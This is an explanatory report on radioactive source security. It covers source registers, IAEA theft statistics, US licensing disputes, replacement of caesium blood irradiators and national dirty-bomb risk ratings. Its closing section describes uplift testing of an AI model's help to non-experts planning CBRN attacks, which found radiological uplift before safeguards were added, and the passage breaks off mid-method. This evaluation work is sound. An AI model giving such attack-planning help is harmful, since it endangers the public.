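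The Code is not legally binding. When the experts finished the text, they suggested four wordings that countries could use to declare their support, three of which included a statement that the declaration created no legal obligations. By August 2025, 153 countries had written to the IAEA to support the Code, but a letter does not prove that a country keeps good records. Registers vary a good deal. Indonesia's, for example, covers only sources from 2010 onwards.

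Although the Code is voluntary, Canada set up its register in 2006 to conform to it, and now requires licence holders to report a domestic transfer of a high-risk source 24 hours beforehand and an export seven days beforehand. The register listed 202,838 sources at the end of 2025, nearly half of them in categories 1 and 2, according to the *National Sealed Source Registry and Sealed Source Tracking System Report for 2025* from the CNSC, Canada's nuclear regulator. In 72 inspections that year, inspectors compared the tracking records with the sources licence holders actually had, and found full compliance in 66. Most of the failures concerned the timing of reports.

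Canadian licence holders lost eight sources in 2025, four of them to theft. All eight were in categories 4 and 5, and all were still missing at the end of the year. The CNSC treats licence holders' continued use of the tracking system as a sign that it works, but this is weak evidence because reporting is compulsory. The inspections, and a year without the loss of a stronger source, are better evidence.

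In the United States, Congress ordered a national tracking system in 2005. The resulting rule (NRC 2006) requires manufacturers to give each tracked source a serial number, and licence holders to report when they make, transfer, receive, dismantle or dispose of one. Licence holders must also check the system's records against their own stock once a year. About 1,300 licence holders began reporting their category 1 and 2 sources in January 2009, according to the NRC.

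Before an American applicant can buy radioactive material, regulators visit any applicant they do not know to check that the material will be kept and used at the location on the licence. The seller must then verify that the buyer's licence covers the type, form and quantity of material. Owners of category 1 and 2 material must also check the backgrounds of staff who can reach it unescorted, watch for attempts to remove it, and plan with the local police. The NRC can penalise owners who neglect these duties.

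### What the theft figures count

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) is the main international record of radioactive material found outside regulatory control or lost from it. Its 145 member countries had reported 4,626 incidents by the end of 2025. Nuclear Engineering International gives the breakdown the IAEA published in March 2026.

| Connection with trafficking or malicious use | Incidents, 1993–2025 | Share |
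|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% |
| Unclear, because the country supplied too little information | 1,120 | 24% |
| Absent or unlikely | 3,147 | 68% |

Most of these incidents were nothing like an attempt to build a dirty bomb. Many began when someone threw a source away improperly, shipped one without permission or found one in scrap metal. About a quarter of all incidents involved contaminated goods or other material rather than a radioactive source or nuclear material, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026).

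The 359 suspicious cases include attempts to sell nuclear material, so the figure is not a count of would-be bombers. Where investigators established a motive, it was usually money. The IAEA describes most traffickers as opportunists with few resources and little technical skill, although a few recent groups seemed better organised.

Countries reported 730 thefts and attempted thefts over the same period. Almost 55% of them, about 400, took place during authorised transport, and the material is still missing in more than 59% of those cases, or roughly 240. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) gives the number still missing as about 400, but that figure matches the total number of transport thefts.

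The IAEA estimates that companies and institutions make 20 million shipments of radioactive material a year. Four hundred thefts in 33 years is about 12 a year, so at the current volume of traffic:

20,000,000 shipments ÷ 12 thefts ≈ 1 theft in 1.7 million shipments

The true rate is probably higher, because reporting is voluntary and only 34 countries reported anything in 2025. Over the past decade, the share of thefts that happen during transport has risen to nearly 70%. This could mean that transport has become less secure or that hospitals and factories have become harder to steal from.

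Most stolen sources seem to be weak. Of the 20 thefts that countries reported in 2024, 18 involved sources in categories 4 and 5, according to JAEA. The other two involved stronger sources, which the authorities recovered. These figures cover only one year, and JAEA also lists an incident of unclear intent in which a category 2 source was still missing at the time of the report. Thieves often want the device containing the source for its resale or scrap value, as the men in Goiânia did. The IAEA has confirmed a link to trafficking in nearly 4% of thefts, or about 29 cases.

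Incident reports to the IAEA rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the agency attributes the increase to countries reporting older cases late. In its first count for 2024, the IAEA (2025) judged only three of the 147 incidents likely to involve trafficking or malicious use.

### The dispute over American licensing rules

GAO recommended in reports from 2019 and 2022 that the NRC tighten its security requirements and its checks on the licences of people who buy radioactive material. The NRC's staff drafted a rule on source security, but the commissioners voted not to go ahead with it. GAO said that nearly all work on these recommendations had stopped by June 2024.

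The NRC defended its position in a June 2025 written reply to GAO's priority recommendations, arguing that sellers already have to verify licences and can ask the regulator to confirm them. It had reminded manufacturers and distributors in 2022 how to recognise a fraudulent licence, and it was preparing to test electronic security features. It also cited a task force of experts from 14 federal agencies and one state organisation, which had found no significant gaps that the government was not already addressing. The NRC's chairman leads that task force by law, so its finding is not fully independent of the NRC.

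The argument over licences stems from a disagreement about what the rules should prevent. The NRC bases its security policy on deaths and injuries from radiation. GAO wants it to consider economic damage and deaths during evacuations as well, and the NNSA already gives heavy weight to economic damage in its own programmes. The accidents and cost studies support GAO's view.

It does not follow that every extra control is worth its cost. Suppose that an attack would cost $30 billion, at the top of Sandia's range, and that stricter rules would cut the yearly chance of one by 1 in 1,000:

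$30 billion × 0.001 = $30 million a year

The rules would then be worth up to $30 million a year to the country. If they cut the chance by only 1 in 100,000, they would be worth $300,000 a year, or less than $14 for each of the country's 22,000 licences. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much the rules cut the chance.

GAO and the NRC were no closer to agreement by 2026. In June, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reported that the NRC had implemented none of GAO's priority recommendations since May 2025. The NRC had, however, carried out all of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier. A bill that would impose some of the security measures was introduced in February 2025 but made no progress in the House of Representatives over the following year.

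The NRC has meanwhile proposed loosening its rules for the strongest sources. The presidential order that led it to review its radiation limits also required it to revise its other regulations. *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), published in April, would drop some security requirements and make others less frequent. The rules apply to about 80,000 quantities of category 1 and 2 material, which the NRC regulates with 40 states.

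The NRC argues that some of these requirements duplicate others, and that one kind of repeat check has never led an owner to withdraw anyone's access. Removing a duplicate would do little harm, but a check that has never caught anyone may still deter people. Strong sources are also stolen so rarely that we could learn little about the effect of weaker rules from a few years without a theft. As of September 2026, the final rule was due on 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that promotes advanced reactors. The existing requirements remain in force until a final rule takes effect.

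### Why disused sources pile up

A source becomes disused when its owner no longer needs it for its licensed purpose. A hospital, for example, may have bought a newer machine, or the source may have become too weak to treat patients quickly, though it is still dangerous. GAO found that owners often put off disposal because it is expensive and difficult. The longer they wait, the greater the chance that someone steals or loses the source.

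An owner might delay disposal because waiting can save money. Suppose disposal costs $100,000, storage costs $2,000 a year, and the owner can earn 5% on money in the bank. Waiting a year earns $5,000 in interest and costs $2,000 in storage, so the owner is $3,000 better off, and the same is true the next year. Meanwhile, neighbours and taxpayers bear most of the risk, and the owner may go bankrupt before paying for disposal.

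For some isotopes waiting is a sensible way to deal with the problem, but for others it achieves almost nothing.

| Isotope | Half-life | Activity left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Iridium-192 | 74 days | Practically none |
| Cobalt-60 | 5.3 years | 7% |
| Caesium-137 | 30 years | 63% |
| Americium-241 | 432 years | 97% |

Owners are normally responsible for paying for disposal. The Code advises regulators to make sure, where appropriate, that money will be available for it, and to consider agreements under which the supplier takes the source back. The NRC requires some licence holders to set aside money or provide a guarantee. In May, the NRC (2026) proposed revising the table it uses to decide how much radioactive material triggers this requirement.

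A guarantee protects taxpayers if the owner goes bankrupt, but it does not stop a solvent owner from putting off disposal. A time limit would deal with the delay more directly. GAO's *High-Risk Radioactive Material* (2023) recommended that the NRC look at ways to minimise how long owners keep disused sources. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed.

Some owners cannot dispose of their sources because the United States has no disposal route for americium-241 of foreign origin. In 2023, GAO asked the NRC to study better long-term storage for it. According to GAO, the NRC had taken no action by April 2025. The NRC later replied that its rules already provide for safe storage and that the Energy Department is mainly responsible for finding a solution.

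### Recovery programmes

Governments sometimes collect sources that owners cannot or will not dispose of themselves. The NNSA runs the main American programme, which also works abroad. In Guatemala in May 2026, a team from the Los Alamos laboratory packed up the part of a disused American radiotherapy machine that contained cobalt-60. Guatemala's energy ministry and its radioactive waste centre helped with local transport and security. The US military's Defense Threat Reduction Agency then took the source to secure storage in the United States (NNSA, 2026).

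Guards and alarms at a hospital need money and attention every year, whereas removing a source permanently ends the risk at that hospital. The source still needs protection during transport and in storage, and the removal itself can go wrong, as it did in Seattle.

An NNSA official called the Guatemalan removal "a massive win for homeland security". That is hard to verify, since nobody is known to have been trying to steal the cobalt. The danger of an accident is better documented, because disused radiotherapy machines led to the deaths in Goiânia and Samut Prakan. Collecting these machines would therefore be worthwhile even if no terrorist ever tried to steal one.

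## Replacing caesium chloride irradiators with X-ray machines

Recovery programmes mostly collect sources that owners no longer want, which leaves the ones still in use. Hospitals that use caesium chloride to irradiate blood can now switch to X-ray machines, which are a good substitute and contain no radioactive material. The United States aims to stop this use of caesium by the end of 2027, and several other countries have already done so.

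### Why hospitals irradiate blood

Donated blood contains white blood cells called T cells, which attack tissue they recognise as foreign. A healthy recipient's immune system normally destroys them. If the recipient's immune system is too weak to do this, the T cells can multiply and attack the skin, liver, gut and bone marrow. This is called transfusion-associated graft-versus-host disease. It can also affect healthy people who receive blood from a close relative, because their immune systems may not recognise the donor's cells as foreign. Doctors have few if any effective treatments, and about 90% of patients die, according to *Implementation of a new cost efficacy method for blood irradiation*.

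Radiation prevents the disease by damaging the T cells' DNA so that the cells cannot multiply. Red blood cells and platelets have no nucleus and do not divide, so they still work after doses that would kill a person. US guidance calls for 25 grays at the centre of the container, about six times the whole-body dose that kills half of untreated people.

Irradiated red cells leak potassium and deteriorate faster in storage (*Current Approaches to the Storage, Processing, and Quality Assessment of RBC*), so doctors reserve irradiation for patients at risk. In 2017 American hospitals and blood centres irradiated about 16% of red cell units and 52% of platelet units, according to the National Academies' *Radioactive Sources* (2021). Some blood centres treat platelets with a chemical and ultraviolet light instead, which also kills bacteria. As of 2021, US regulators had approved no such treatment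 for red cells, so hospitals still needed irradiators.

### How the two machines work

A caesium irradiator contains capsules of pressed caesium chloride inside a heavy lead shield. The operator loads blood bags into a canister, which rotates near the caesium so that all the blood gets a similar dose. The caesium gives off gamma rays all the time, even when the machine is not in use. An X-ray irradiator produces X-rays by firing electrons at a metal target, and it stops producing them when the operator switches off the power.

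Security officials worry most about caesium chloride, even though caesium-137 makes up only about 4% of the category 1 and 2 sources in the United States and cobalt-60 makes up 90%. Caesium chloride concerns them because it spreads more easily than solid cobalt, is harder to clean up, as in Goiânia, and is kept at hospitals and universities across the country. The National Academies gave these reasons in general terms, without claiming that every strong source poses an unacceptable risk.

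Making the caesium less soluble would also reduce the danger. India produces caesium in glass for blood irradiators, but the glass contains much less caesium per gram than caesium chloride, so manufacturers would have to redesign existing machines to use it.

### Performance and cost

| | Caesium irradiator | X-ray irradiator |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents graft-versus-host disease | Yes | Yes |
| Exposure time | About 5 minutes when new, then longer each year | About 5 minutes |
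| Reliability | Better than early X-ray machines | Poor in early models, good in recent ones |
| Purchase price, 2021 | $200,000 to $350,000 | About $270,000 |
| Maintenance | Low, with a yearly check of the dose | Higher, with a new X-ray tube about every five years |
| Disposal | About $500,000, by the NNSA's estimate | No radioactive waste |

The medical evidence favours neither machine. According to the review *Cold-stored platelets*, several studies found that gamma rays and X-rays were similarly effective at stopping T cells and had similar effects on platelets stored at room temperature. Only one study had compared them for platelets in extended cold storage, and it also found no difference.

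Radioactive decay gradually slows a caesium machine down. If a new one takes 5 minutes, the time needed after t years is:

exposure time = 5 minutes × 2^(t/30)

This gives about 7 minutes after 15 years and 10 minutes after 30. Hungary's blood service, which handles more than 550,000 units of blood a year, noticed that its caesium machines got slower every year, according to NNSA (2024).

Breakdowns of X-ray machines used to be the best reason for keeping caesium irradiators. The first X-ray blood irradiators, which US regulators approved in 1999, failed so often that several blood banks bought spares or arranged to use a neighbour's machine. In February 2009 regulators approved a model with a redesigned tube that withstood heat better. The American Red Cross had installed 37 X-ray irradiators by April 2021, and they needed very few major repairs despite heavy daily use.

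European users were less enthusiastic in a 2013 survey of nine countries, summarised in Øvergaard and Saxebøl's *Norway is phasing out gamma based blood irradiators*. The users said X-ray machines worked well but broke down more often in warm rooms, were expensive to maintain and needed a steady power supply. Only a few of those countries had any X-ray machines, so the survey reflects limited experience.

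Estimates of disposal costs differ more than tenfold. In 2007 suppliers charged about $35,000 to $45,000 to take away a caesium irradiator, according to the National Academies' *Implementation Options for Encouraging Replacement of Radionuclide Radiation Sources with Alternatives*. That price covered labour and shipping. The supplier might then refurbish the machine and sell it abroad, which would only move the risk to another country. The NNSA's $500,000 is its own estimate of what owners save when the agency removes and disposes of a machine for them.

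### The 2008 advice and the American programme

In 2005, Congress asked for a study of alternatives to strong radioactive sources. The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, published the resulting report, *Radiation Source Use and Replacement*, in 2008. It recommended that the government eliminate category 1 and 2 caesium chloride sources by ending licences for new ones, giving owners incentives to retire old ones, and banning exports except for disposal. About 550 licence holders then had roughly 1,100 caesium chloride irradiators.

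The NRC rejected a ban on caesium chloride in April 2009. It argued that a ban before a replacement was available would be "counterproductive" and would harm medical care, research and emergency response, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Backs Continued Use of Cesium Chloride Radiation Sources* (2009). This concern was reasonable then, because the more reliable X-ray machine had been approved only two months earlier, but it is much weaker today for blood irradiators. The NRC did not change its policy as the machines improved, and between 2015 and mid-2020 American regulators granted or amended 16 licences to add strong caesium-137 sources.

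The government did adopt the idea of incentives. NNSA's *Cesium Irradiator Replacement Project* describes a voluntary scheme that the agency launched in 2014. The scheme pays up to half the price of an X-ray machine and removes the caesium machine free of charge. Owners get the money only once the new machine is working and the old one is gone.

A rough calculation shows why the subsidy matters. Suppose a hospital's caesium machine could run for another ten years, and the hospital discounts future costs at 6% a year after inflation. Buying a $270,000 X-ray machine now instead of in ten years costs it about $119,000 in today's money. Ten years of service contracts, at the 2007 price of $10,600 a year, cost another $78,000. The subsidy covers $135,000:

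$119,000 + $78,000 − $135,000 = $62,000

The hospital is still $62,000 worse off before counting disposal. But if it would otherwise pay more than about $111,000 to dispose of the caesium ten years from now, switching now saves money. Lower security costs strengthen the case for switching.

The U.S. Code's *Acceleration of replacement of cesium blood irradiation sources*, enacted in 2018, requires the NNSA's programmes to aim to eliminate caesium chloride blood irradiators by 31 December 2027. Participation is voluntary, so a hospital that keeps its machine after that date would not be breaking this law. But the law requires the NNSA to run the programmes only until then, so owners who wait may lose the subsidy.

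By February 2026, 94% of American caesium blood irradiators had been removed or were under contract for removal, and the NNSA said it was on track to meet the deadline (*Making America safer*, 2026). The share already removed is probably lower, since a machine under contract may still be in a hospital. In April, South Carolina became the 13th state or territory without high-risk caesium-137 (Nuclear News, *Last of Cs-137 irradiators removed from South Carolina*, 2026). In July, the NNSA (2026) announced that North Dakota was the 14th, but it did not update the 94% figure.

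NNSA and laboratory staff credit this progress to the subsidy, better X-ray machines and stricter rules for owners of radioactive sources (Garrison, Itamura and colleagues, *Radiological Security Through Cesium Irradiator Replacement in the United States*). Nobody has a comparison group that would separate the effects of the three.

### Why research irradiators are harder to replace

Universities and laboratories use similar machines to irradiate cells, mice and materials. The 2027 goal does not cover these research irradiators, although in 2018 the NNSA had hoped to replace them by then along with blood irradiators. Progress has been slower than with blood irradiators. In July 2025, 91% of caesium blood irradiators but only 61% of research irradiators had been removed or were under contract, according to Hirsch's *Office of Radiological Security* (2025). The NNSA had by then removed 373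 blood irradiators and 273 research irradiators. These figures imply that at least 37 blood irradiators and 175 research irradiators remained without a contract.

Blood banks only have to deliver a dose that regulators have specified, but researchers have to know whether X-rays will have the same effect as gamma rays in a particular experiment. The X-rays generally have less energy than caesium's gamma rays, so they penetrate less deeply and can burn an animal's skin before enough radiation reaches its internal organs. In one comparison, a 320-kilovolt X-ray machine matched caesium to a depth of 4 centimetres in tissue, while a 160-kilovolt machine matched it to less than 2 centimetres. The shallower penetration is usually manageable with mice but more difficult to manage with larger animals.

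Researchers also want to compare new results with years of earlier ones, which may mean running both machines side by side for weeks or months. Few have money set aside for that. The National Academies recommended that federal agencies support these comparisons and publish the results, so that each laboratory would not have to start from scratch.

Replacement is possible despite these difficulties. In 2018 the University of California, which used most of its irradiators for research, was replacing more than 90% of them. It involved researchers in the decisions and allowed exceptions where X-rays could not do the same job. Ending all use of caesium chloride will take longer, because laboratories also use it to calibrate radiation detectors. In 2021 there was no obvious alternative for calibration, and nobody was funding research to find one.

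### Replacement in other countries

| Country | Main approach | Result for caesium blood irradiators |
|---|---|---|
| France | National plan; owners had to justify keeping caesium | All 30 replaced between 2006 and 2016 |
| Norway | Rules requiring substitution where practical | All 13 replaced by 2015 |
| Japan | Left to owners | More than 80% replaced by 2017 |
| Hungary | Agreement with the United States, which paid for new machines | All replaced between 2021 and 2023 |
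| Lebanon | Cooperation with the United States | Last one removed in 2026 |

French regulators consulted the national blood service and research institutes before requiring the switch to X-ray machines, and concluded that X-rays would not harm patients or interrupt the blood supply. Norway acted after the terrorist attacks of July 2011 and a government study of the economic effects of a dirty bomb, according to *Case Study* (Bieniawski, Iliopulos and Nalabandian, 2017). One Norwegian hospital had already switched voluntarily. It had some technical problems at first but said it would make the same choice again.

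Japan had no such requirement. Bieniawski and colleagues attribute its progress partly to the cost of complying with radiation rules and to public fear after Fukushima. Their evidence comes from conversations with Hitachi, which sells X-ray irradiators, but the explanation is plausible because owners of X-ray machines avoid most of that cost.

In Hungary, the United States paid for four X-ray machines and the building work, while the national blood service paid to remove the caesium. NNSA (2026) reports that it worked with four facilities in Lebanon from 2019 and removed the last caesium blood irradiator from the American University of Beirut's medical centre. Outside help may be essential where hospitals lack money, reliable electricity or technicians. The National Academies advise improving security around existing sources where local conditions cannot yet support an alternative.

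### Voluntary or compulsory replacement

Hospitals bear little of the cost of a possible attack, so governments use subsidies or rules to speed up replacement. Suppose the American programme cost $635,000 a machine, half the price of an X-ray irradiator plus $500,000 for removal, for the roughly 715 blood and research irradiators in use in 2018:

715 machines × $635,000 ≈ $454 million

If an attack would cost $30 billion, the programme would pay for itself if it removed a 1.5% chance of one over the machines' remaining lives. Nobody knows whether the chance was that high. The extra cost is lower than the programme's full cost, because someone would eventually have had to dispose of the caesium. Early removal also brings forward the risk of an accident like the one in Seattle, rather than creating a new risk.

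Compulsion may not explain why France and Norway finished sooner than the United States, because they also had far fewer machines, and a national blood service or public hospitals owned them. Hungary's national blood service also completed the switch quickly, without a ban. Swiss officials had persuaded most hospitals to switch by the end of 2021 by pointing to the rising costs of disposal and security, according to the European ALARA Network's *ALARA Newsletter 47* (2022). Switzerland reported clearing out its caesium blood irradiators in 2024.

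Stricter rules can also reduce the number of caesium sources without a ban. Canada began requiring certification of every source and device in 2000 and tightened security. By early 2007 the number of strong caesium chloride sources had fallen by about half, as many owners decided that little-used machines weren't worth certifying. By the same logic, the NRC's 2026 proposal to loosen security requirements could slow replacement by making caesium machines cheaper to keep.

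A ban on new caesium irradiators would take decades to work on its own, because the machines last 20 to 30 years. Its main value would be to stop owners from buying new ones while taxpayers pay to remove old ones. For blood irradiators, such a ban would now do patients little harm, and the case for forcing existing owners to switch is strongest for the few who have refused free removal. For research, the French requirement to justify keeping caesium is a better model than a ban, because it would still allow experiments that X-rays cannot reproduce.

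## How governments rate the risk of a radiological attack

How much a government should spend on replacing caesium depends partly on how likely an attack is. Several European governments publish ratings of the risks they face. Britain rates an attack with unconventional weapons as less likely than an ordinary terrorist attack, while Switzerland expects a dirty bomb to cost more than a conventional bombing. The governments' estimates of the damage are better founded than their judgements of how likely or plausible an attack is.

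### How a risk register works

A national risk register lists and scores emergencies that could affect a whole country. A category like "terrorism" is too vague to score, so officials first write a specific scenario. They then estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and plot the two scores on a matrix. Risks that score high on both usually get the most attention.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), each scenario is the worst plausible version of a risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. Impact runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and depends on the most severe of seven kinds of harm, which include harm to people, economic loss and disruption of essential services. Likelihood has five bands,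 from below 0.2% to above 25%.

The likelihood of an attack covers the next two years, because threats from people can change quickly, while the likelihood of an accident or natural disaster covers five. This makes the matrix slightly misleading. If an attack has a chance p over two years, and the threat stays constant, then:

chance over five years = 1 − (1 − p)^2.5

An attack with a 1% to 5% chance over two years has about a 2.5% to 12% chance over five years. A flood in the same column of the matrix is less than half as likely as the attack.

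### The British ratings combine several weapons

The British register has three entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The table compares them with an ordinary terrorist attack in a public place.

| Attack | Likelihood within two years | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN, most harmful version | Under 1% | Catastrophic |
| CBRN, middle version | 1% to 5% | Significant |
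| CBRN, least harmful version | 5% to 25% | Limited |
| Terrorist attack in a public place | Over 25% | Significant |

The three CBRN entries probably correspond to the larger, medium and smaller attacks in earlier ratings. Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) still used that split in April. The ordinary attack has the same impact score as the middle CBRN attack but is at least five times as likely. In an earlier edition of the register, the UK Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* said that terrorists in Britain were more likely to use knives, vehicles or improvised explosives.

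In the 2023 register, a larger-scale CBRN attack was rated catastrophic, with a likelihood of 1% to 5%, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The likelihood of the most harmful version is now rated below 1%. Officials may believe the threat has fallen, or they may have rewritten the scenario, and the scores alone don't show which.

None of these scores is for a dirty bomb alone. The Cabinet Office described its earlier CBRN ratings as averages of several scenarios, so the catastrophic score could come mainly from a biological or nuclear attack. The likelihoods may also be mostly about chemical weapons. In the START database, only three of the 240 CBRN plots that ended in the use of a weapon were radiological. If the same proportion applied to a 1% to 5% chance of a CBRN attack, the chance of a radiological one would be:

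1% to 5% × 3/240 ≈ 0.01% to 0.06%

That would put it in the lowest British band. The calculation is only an illustration, because most of those 240 attacks were small and the mix of weapons in serious attacks might be different. But it shows that a combined rating is a poor guide to the risk from any one weapon.

### The Swiss dirty bomb scenario

Switzerland rates a dirty bomb separately. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Anschlag mit Dirty Bomb* (2026) describes a scenario in which a bomb containing caesium explodes outside a city's main railway station during the Friday rush hour. The blast and flying fragments kill 20 people. About ten more die in the crush or in road accidents as people flee. Nobody develops acute radiation syndrome, and researchers cannot detect any rise in cancer even years later.

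The contamination exceeds the official guideline up to about six kilometres downwind. Tens of thousands of people have to leave temporarily, and about 10,000 of them need somewhere to stay for days or weeks. Train disruption affects half a million people for an average of two weeks. Recovery takes about three years. The office puts the cost of the response and property damage at 5 billion Swiss francs, and lost economic output at another 8 billion.

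The office counts each death as a loss of 7.4 million francs when it adds up the total damage, so the deaths in this scenario come to:

30 deaths × 7.4 million francs = 222 million francs

That is less than 2% of the 13 billion francs in economic losses. The deaths from people fleeing are the least convincing part of the scenario, since most people have stayed fairly calm in past radiation emergencies. But leaving those deaths out would barely change the total.

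Cost would probably also decide the score under the British system. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, a "moderate" impact in the 2026 register means up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. Thirty deaths would therefore count as moderate at most, but 13 billion francs is more than ten times the cost for that score.

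### How the dirty bomb compares with other attacks

In its *Bericht zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026), Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection ranks the dirty bomb second among deliberate acts by total damage, behind armed conflict. It ranks ahead of a conventional attack, in which five bombs explode on trains at a station, and ahead of all the chemical and biological attacks, which include a release of smallpox at a trade fair, an anthrax letter at a post office and a sarin attack at an airport. No Swiss scenario involves terrorists with a nuclear bomb.

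This ranking depends heavily on how officials wrote the scenarios. The smallpox outbreak, for example, ends within 90 days, and one that spread around the world could easily do more damage than a dirty bomb. In the 2020 analysis, an attack with bacteria ranked seventh among all hazards by damage and a dirty bomb eighth (Brem, 2021). The dirty bomb has since moved ahead, but the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026) indicates that the office had heavily revised the bacterial scenario, so the new order may not reflect any change in the threat from terrorists.

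Swiss officials do not estimate the probability of deliberate acts, because there are few past cases and threats change quickly. Instead, experts rate each scenario's plausibility on a five-class scale. They consider whether anyone has the intent and ability to carry it out, and whether it is feasible. They rated armed conflict the least plausible of the deliberate acts. The acts they considered clearly more plausible include poisoning with a toxin and attacks with conventional explosives or a toxic industrial chemical. The officials do not list the dirty bomb among these, so it probably falls between them and armed conflict.

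A plausibility score cannot be multiplied by the damage to give an expected yearly loss, which the office does calculate for natural disasters. It expects a severe earthquake about once in 1,200 years, with an average loss of about 130 million francs a year. For a dirty bomb to match that, its yearly chance would have to be:

130 million francs ÷ 13 billion francs = 1%

A dirty bomb attack ranks high for damage, but it is not one of Switzerland's greatest risks. It would be one only if such attacks happened there about once a century, which would be a very high rate for one small country, given that there has been no known attack anywhere.

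The National Academies committee compared radiological and nuclear attacks in the United States but gave no scores or probabilities. It thought terrorists were highly unlikely to obtain a complete nuclear weapon from a state, although this would be the most destructive possibility. It judged a dirty bomb or hidden source more likely than an improvised nuclear device. Like the Swiss office, the committee expected the main effects of a dirty bomb to be economic and psychological. It thought an attack on a major seaport or transport hub could do economic damage out of proportion to the size of the device.

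### Why the likelihood is so uncertain

The historical record cannot tell officials which likelihood band to choose. No terrorist is known to have detonated a dirty bomb in the 31 years since the Chechen package in Moscow. Suppose the worldwide chance of an attack had been 9% every year. The chance of getting through all 31 years without one would have been:

(1 − 0.09)^31 ≈ 5%

The lack of attacks is therefore good evidence against a worldwide chance much above 9% a year, but it is compatible with almost any lower chance. For a country that faced a tenth of the world's risk, the chance of an attack over two years could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 2%, a range that covers three of the five British bands.

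Officials have to rely on expert judgement. In the Swiss workshops, between 7 and 20 specialists made their own estimates, discussed them and then agreed on a score. This can correct individual mistakes and draw on more knowledge than any one person has. But agreement doesn't show that a score is accurate, and there has been no dirty bomb attack to check the scores against. Of the roughly 265 people who contributed to the whole analysis, 68% worked in the public sector and only 6% in academia. People who work on a threat every day may know the most about it but also overrate it.

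A plausibility rating also depends on how specific the scenario is. The Swiss experts considered individual cyberattacks highly plausible, but thought a coordinated campaign against several sectors only somewhat plausible, because it would be difficult and they saw no likely perpetrator. The dirty bomb rating is likewise for a particular kind of attack on a city station. A smaller release or a false claim could be much more plausible.

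An attack's inclusion in a risk register doesn't mean it is likely. According to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk can generally be included in the classified British assessment if it has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. An attack can also qualify without such an estimate if there is credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country is vulnerable.

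Outsiders cannot examine that evidence. The UK Cabinet Office reported that the classified assessment it finished in 2022 used 25,000 pieces of data and drew on hundreds of experts, including some from the intelligence agencies. Secrecy is sometimes justified. While Western agencies kept quiet about the cobalt in Mosul, for example, any public rating would have left out an important fact. But it also means nobody outside government can tell whether a high rating reflects a known group or general caution.

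### Whether governments overstate or neglect the risk

The physicist Richard Muller, who objected to classing dirty bombs as weapons of mass destruction, thinks governments exaggerate the danger. The record of plots supports him on how likely an attack is. The UK government partly agrees with him. It considers the malicious release of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials a major threat to national security, but considers their use in an attack "significantly less likely than a conventional attack".

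The Atlantic Council thinks Europe neglects the risk. It points out that the United States bought and maintains the radiation detectors on the European Union's outer land borders. American police and emergency crews have 48,000 detectors across 14 urban areas, while no European city has a comparable programme. Europe's shared warning systems were set up after the Chernobyl disaster and mainly track large clouds of contamination. The think tank wants the EU to pay for a detection network from its 2028–2034 budget.

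The gap in equipment is real, but the think tank's evidence of a growing threat is weak. Besides the Kensington Gardens claim, it cites a banknote that set off a detector at the Polish border in April 2026, with a reading 1,905 times the permitted level. A contaminated banknote is not a weapon, and a multiple of a legal limit does not show what dose anyone received. The think tank also warns that 440 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium are unaccounted for and could end up in a dirty bomb. That uranium is much less radioactive than caesium or cobalt, so it matters far more for nuclear weapons than for dirty bombs.

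GAO makes a better case that governments neglect part of the risk, because the NRC leaves economic damage out of its security rules. By the NRC's measure, the Swiss scenario would hardly count, since the radiation kills nobody and makes nobody acutely ill, yet the Swiss office expects losses of 13 billion francs. GAO can therefore be right that security rules should take economic damage into account even if Muller is right that an attack is unlikely and would kill few people.

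### Whether the ratings take account of AI

None of these assessments separately adjusts its rating of radiological attacks for AI. The British government says it monitors how AI affects the risks in its register, but the example it gives is cyberattacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. It treats AI itself mainly as a long-term problem, which it assesses outside the register. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such problems.

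AI may still have influenced the British CBRN ratings. Officials responsible for each risk in the register must show how long-term problems, including AI, could make that risk worse. If they concluded that AI helps people plan a CBRN attack, they could have raised its likelihood rating without publishing the reason.

The Swiss dossier on dirty bombs does not mention AI, although it predicts that false information on social media will increase distrust of the authorities. The National Academies committee thought that American efforts against nuclear and radiological terrorism had not fully adapted to AI. To counter disinformation, it recommended teaching the public how people use false or misleading information during a crisis. It also suggested training trusted local scientists and doctors to help officials get safety advice to the public.

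An unchanged rating is weak evidence that AI has made no difference, because even a large effect might not show up in ratings like these. If AI doubled the chance of an attack within two years from 1.5% to 3%, the risk would stay in the same British band. The Swiss update their analysis only every five years, and AI models can change a great deal in that time.

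## What tests of AI assistance have measured

Researchers can test more directly whether AI helps people plan attacks, which risk ratings are too coarse to show. They give some people an AI model and others only ordinary public tools, and experts compare the two groups' plans. The difference is called the model's uplift. Gupta and colleagues, whose count of past plots appears above, list ten earlier studies of this kind. Nine were mainly about biological weapons, and none was specifically about radiological ones.

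In July 2026, a team from Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights published a study that separately tested whether an AI model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The team found that the model gave them a material advantage only in planning a radiological attack. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model passed a retest. The study is the most direct evidence so far that AI could make a radiological attack easier to plan, but some of its figures are easy to misread.

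### How the study worked

The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. The study had 527 usable participants, although the reported group sizes add up to 531. The researchers assigned participants to a weapon type based on what the participants had studied. Those in the radiological part needed at least one college course that covered radiation, but could not have a degree in physics or a related field.

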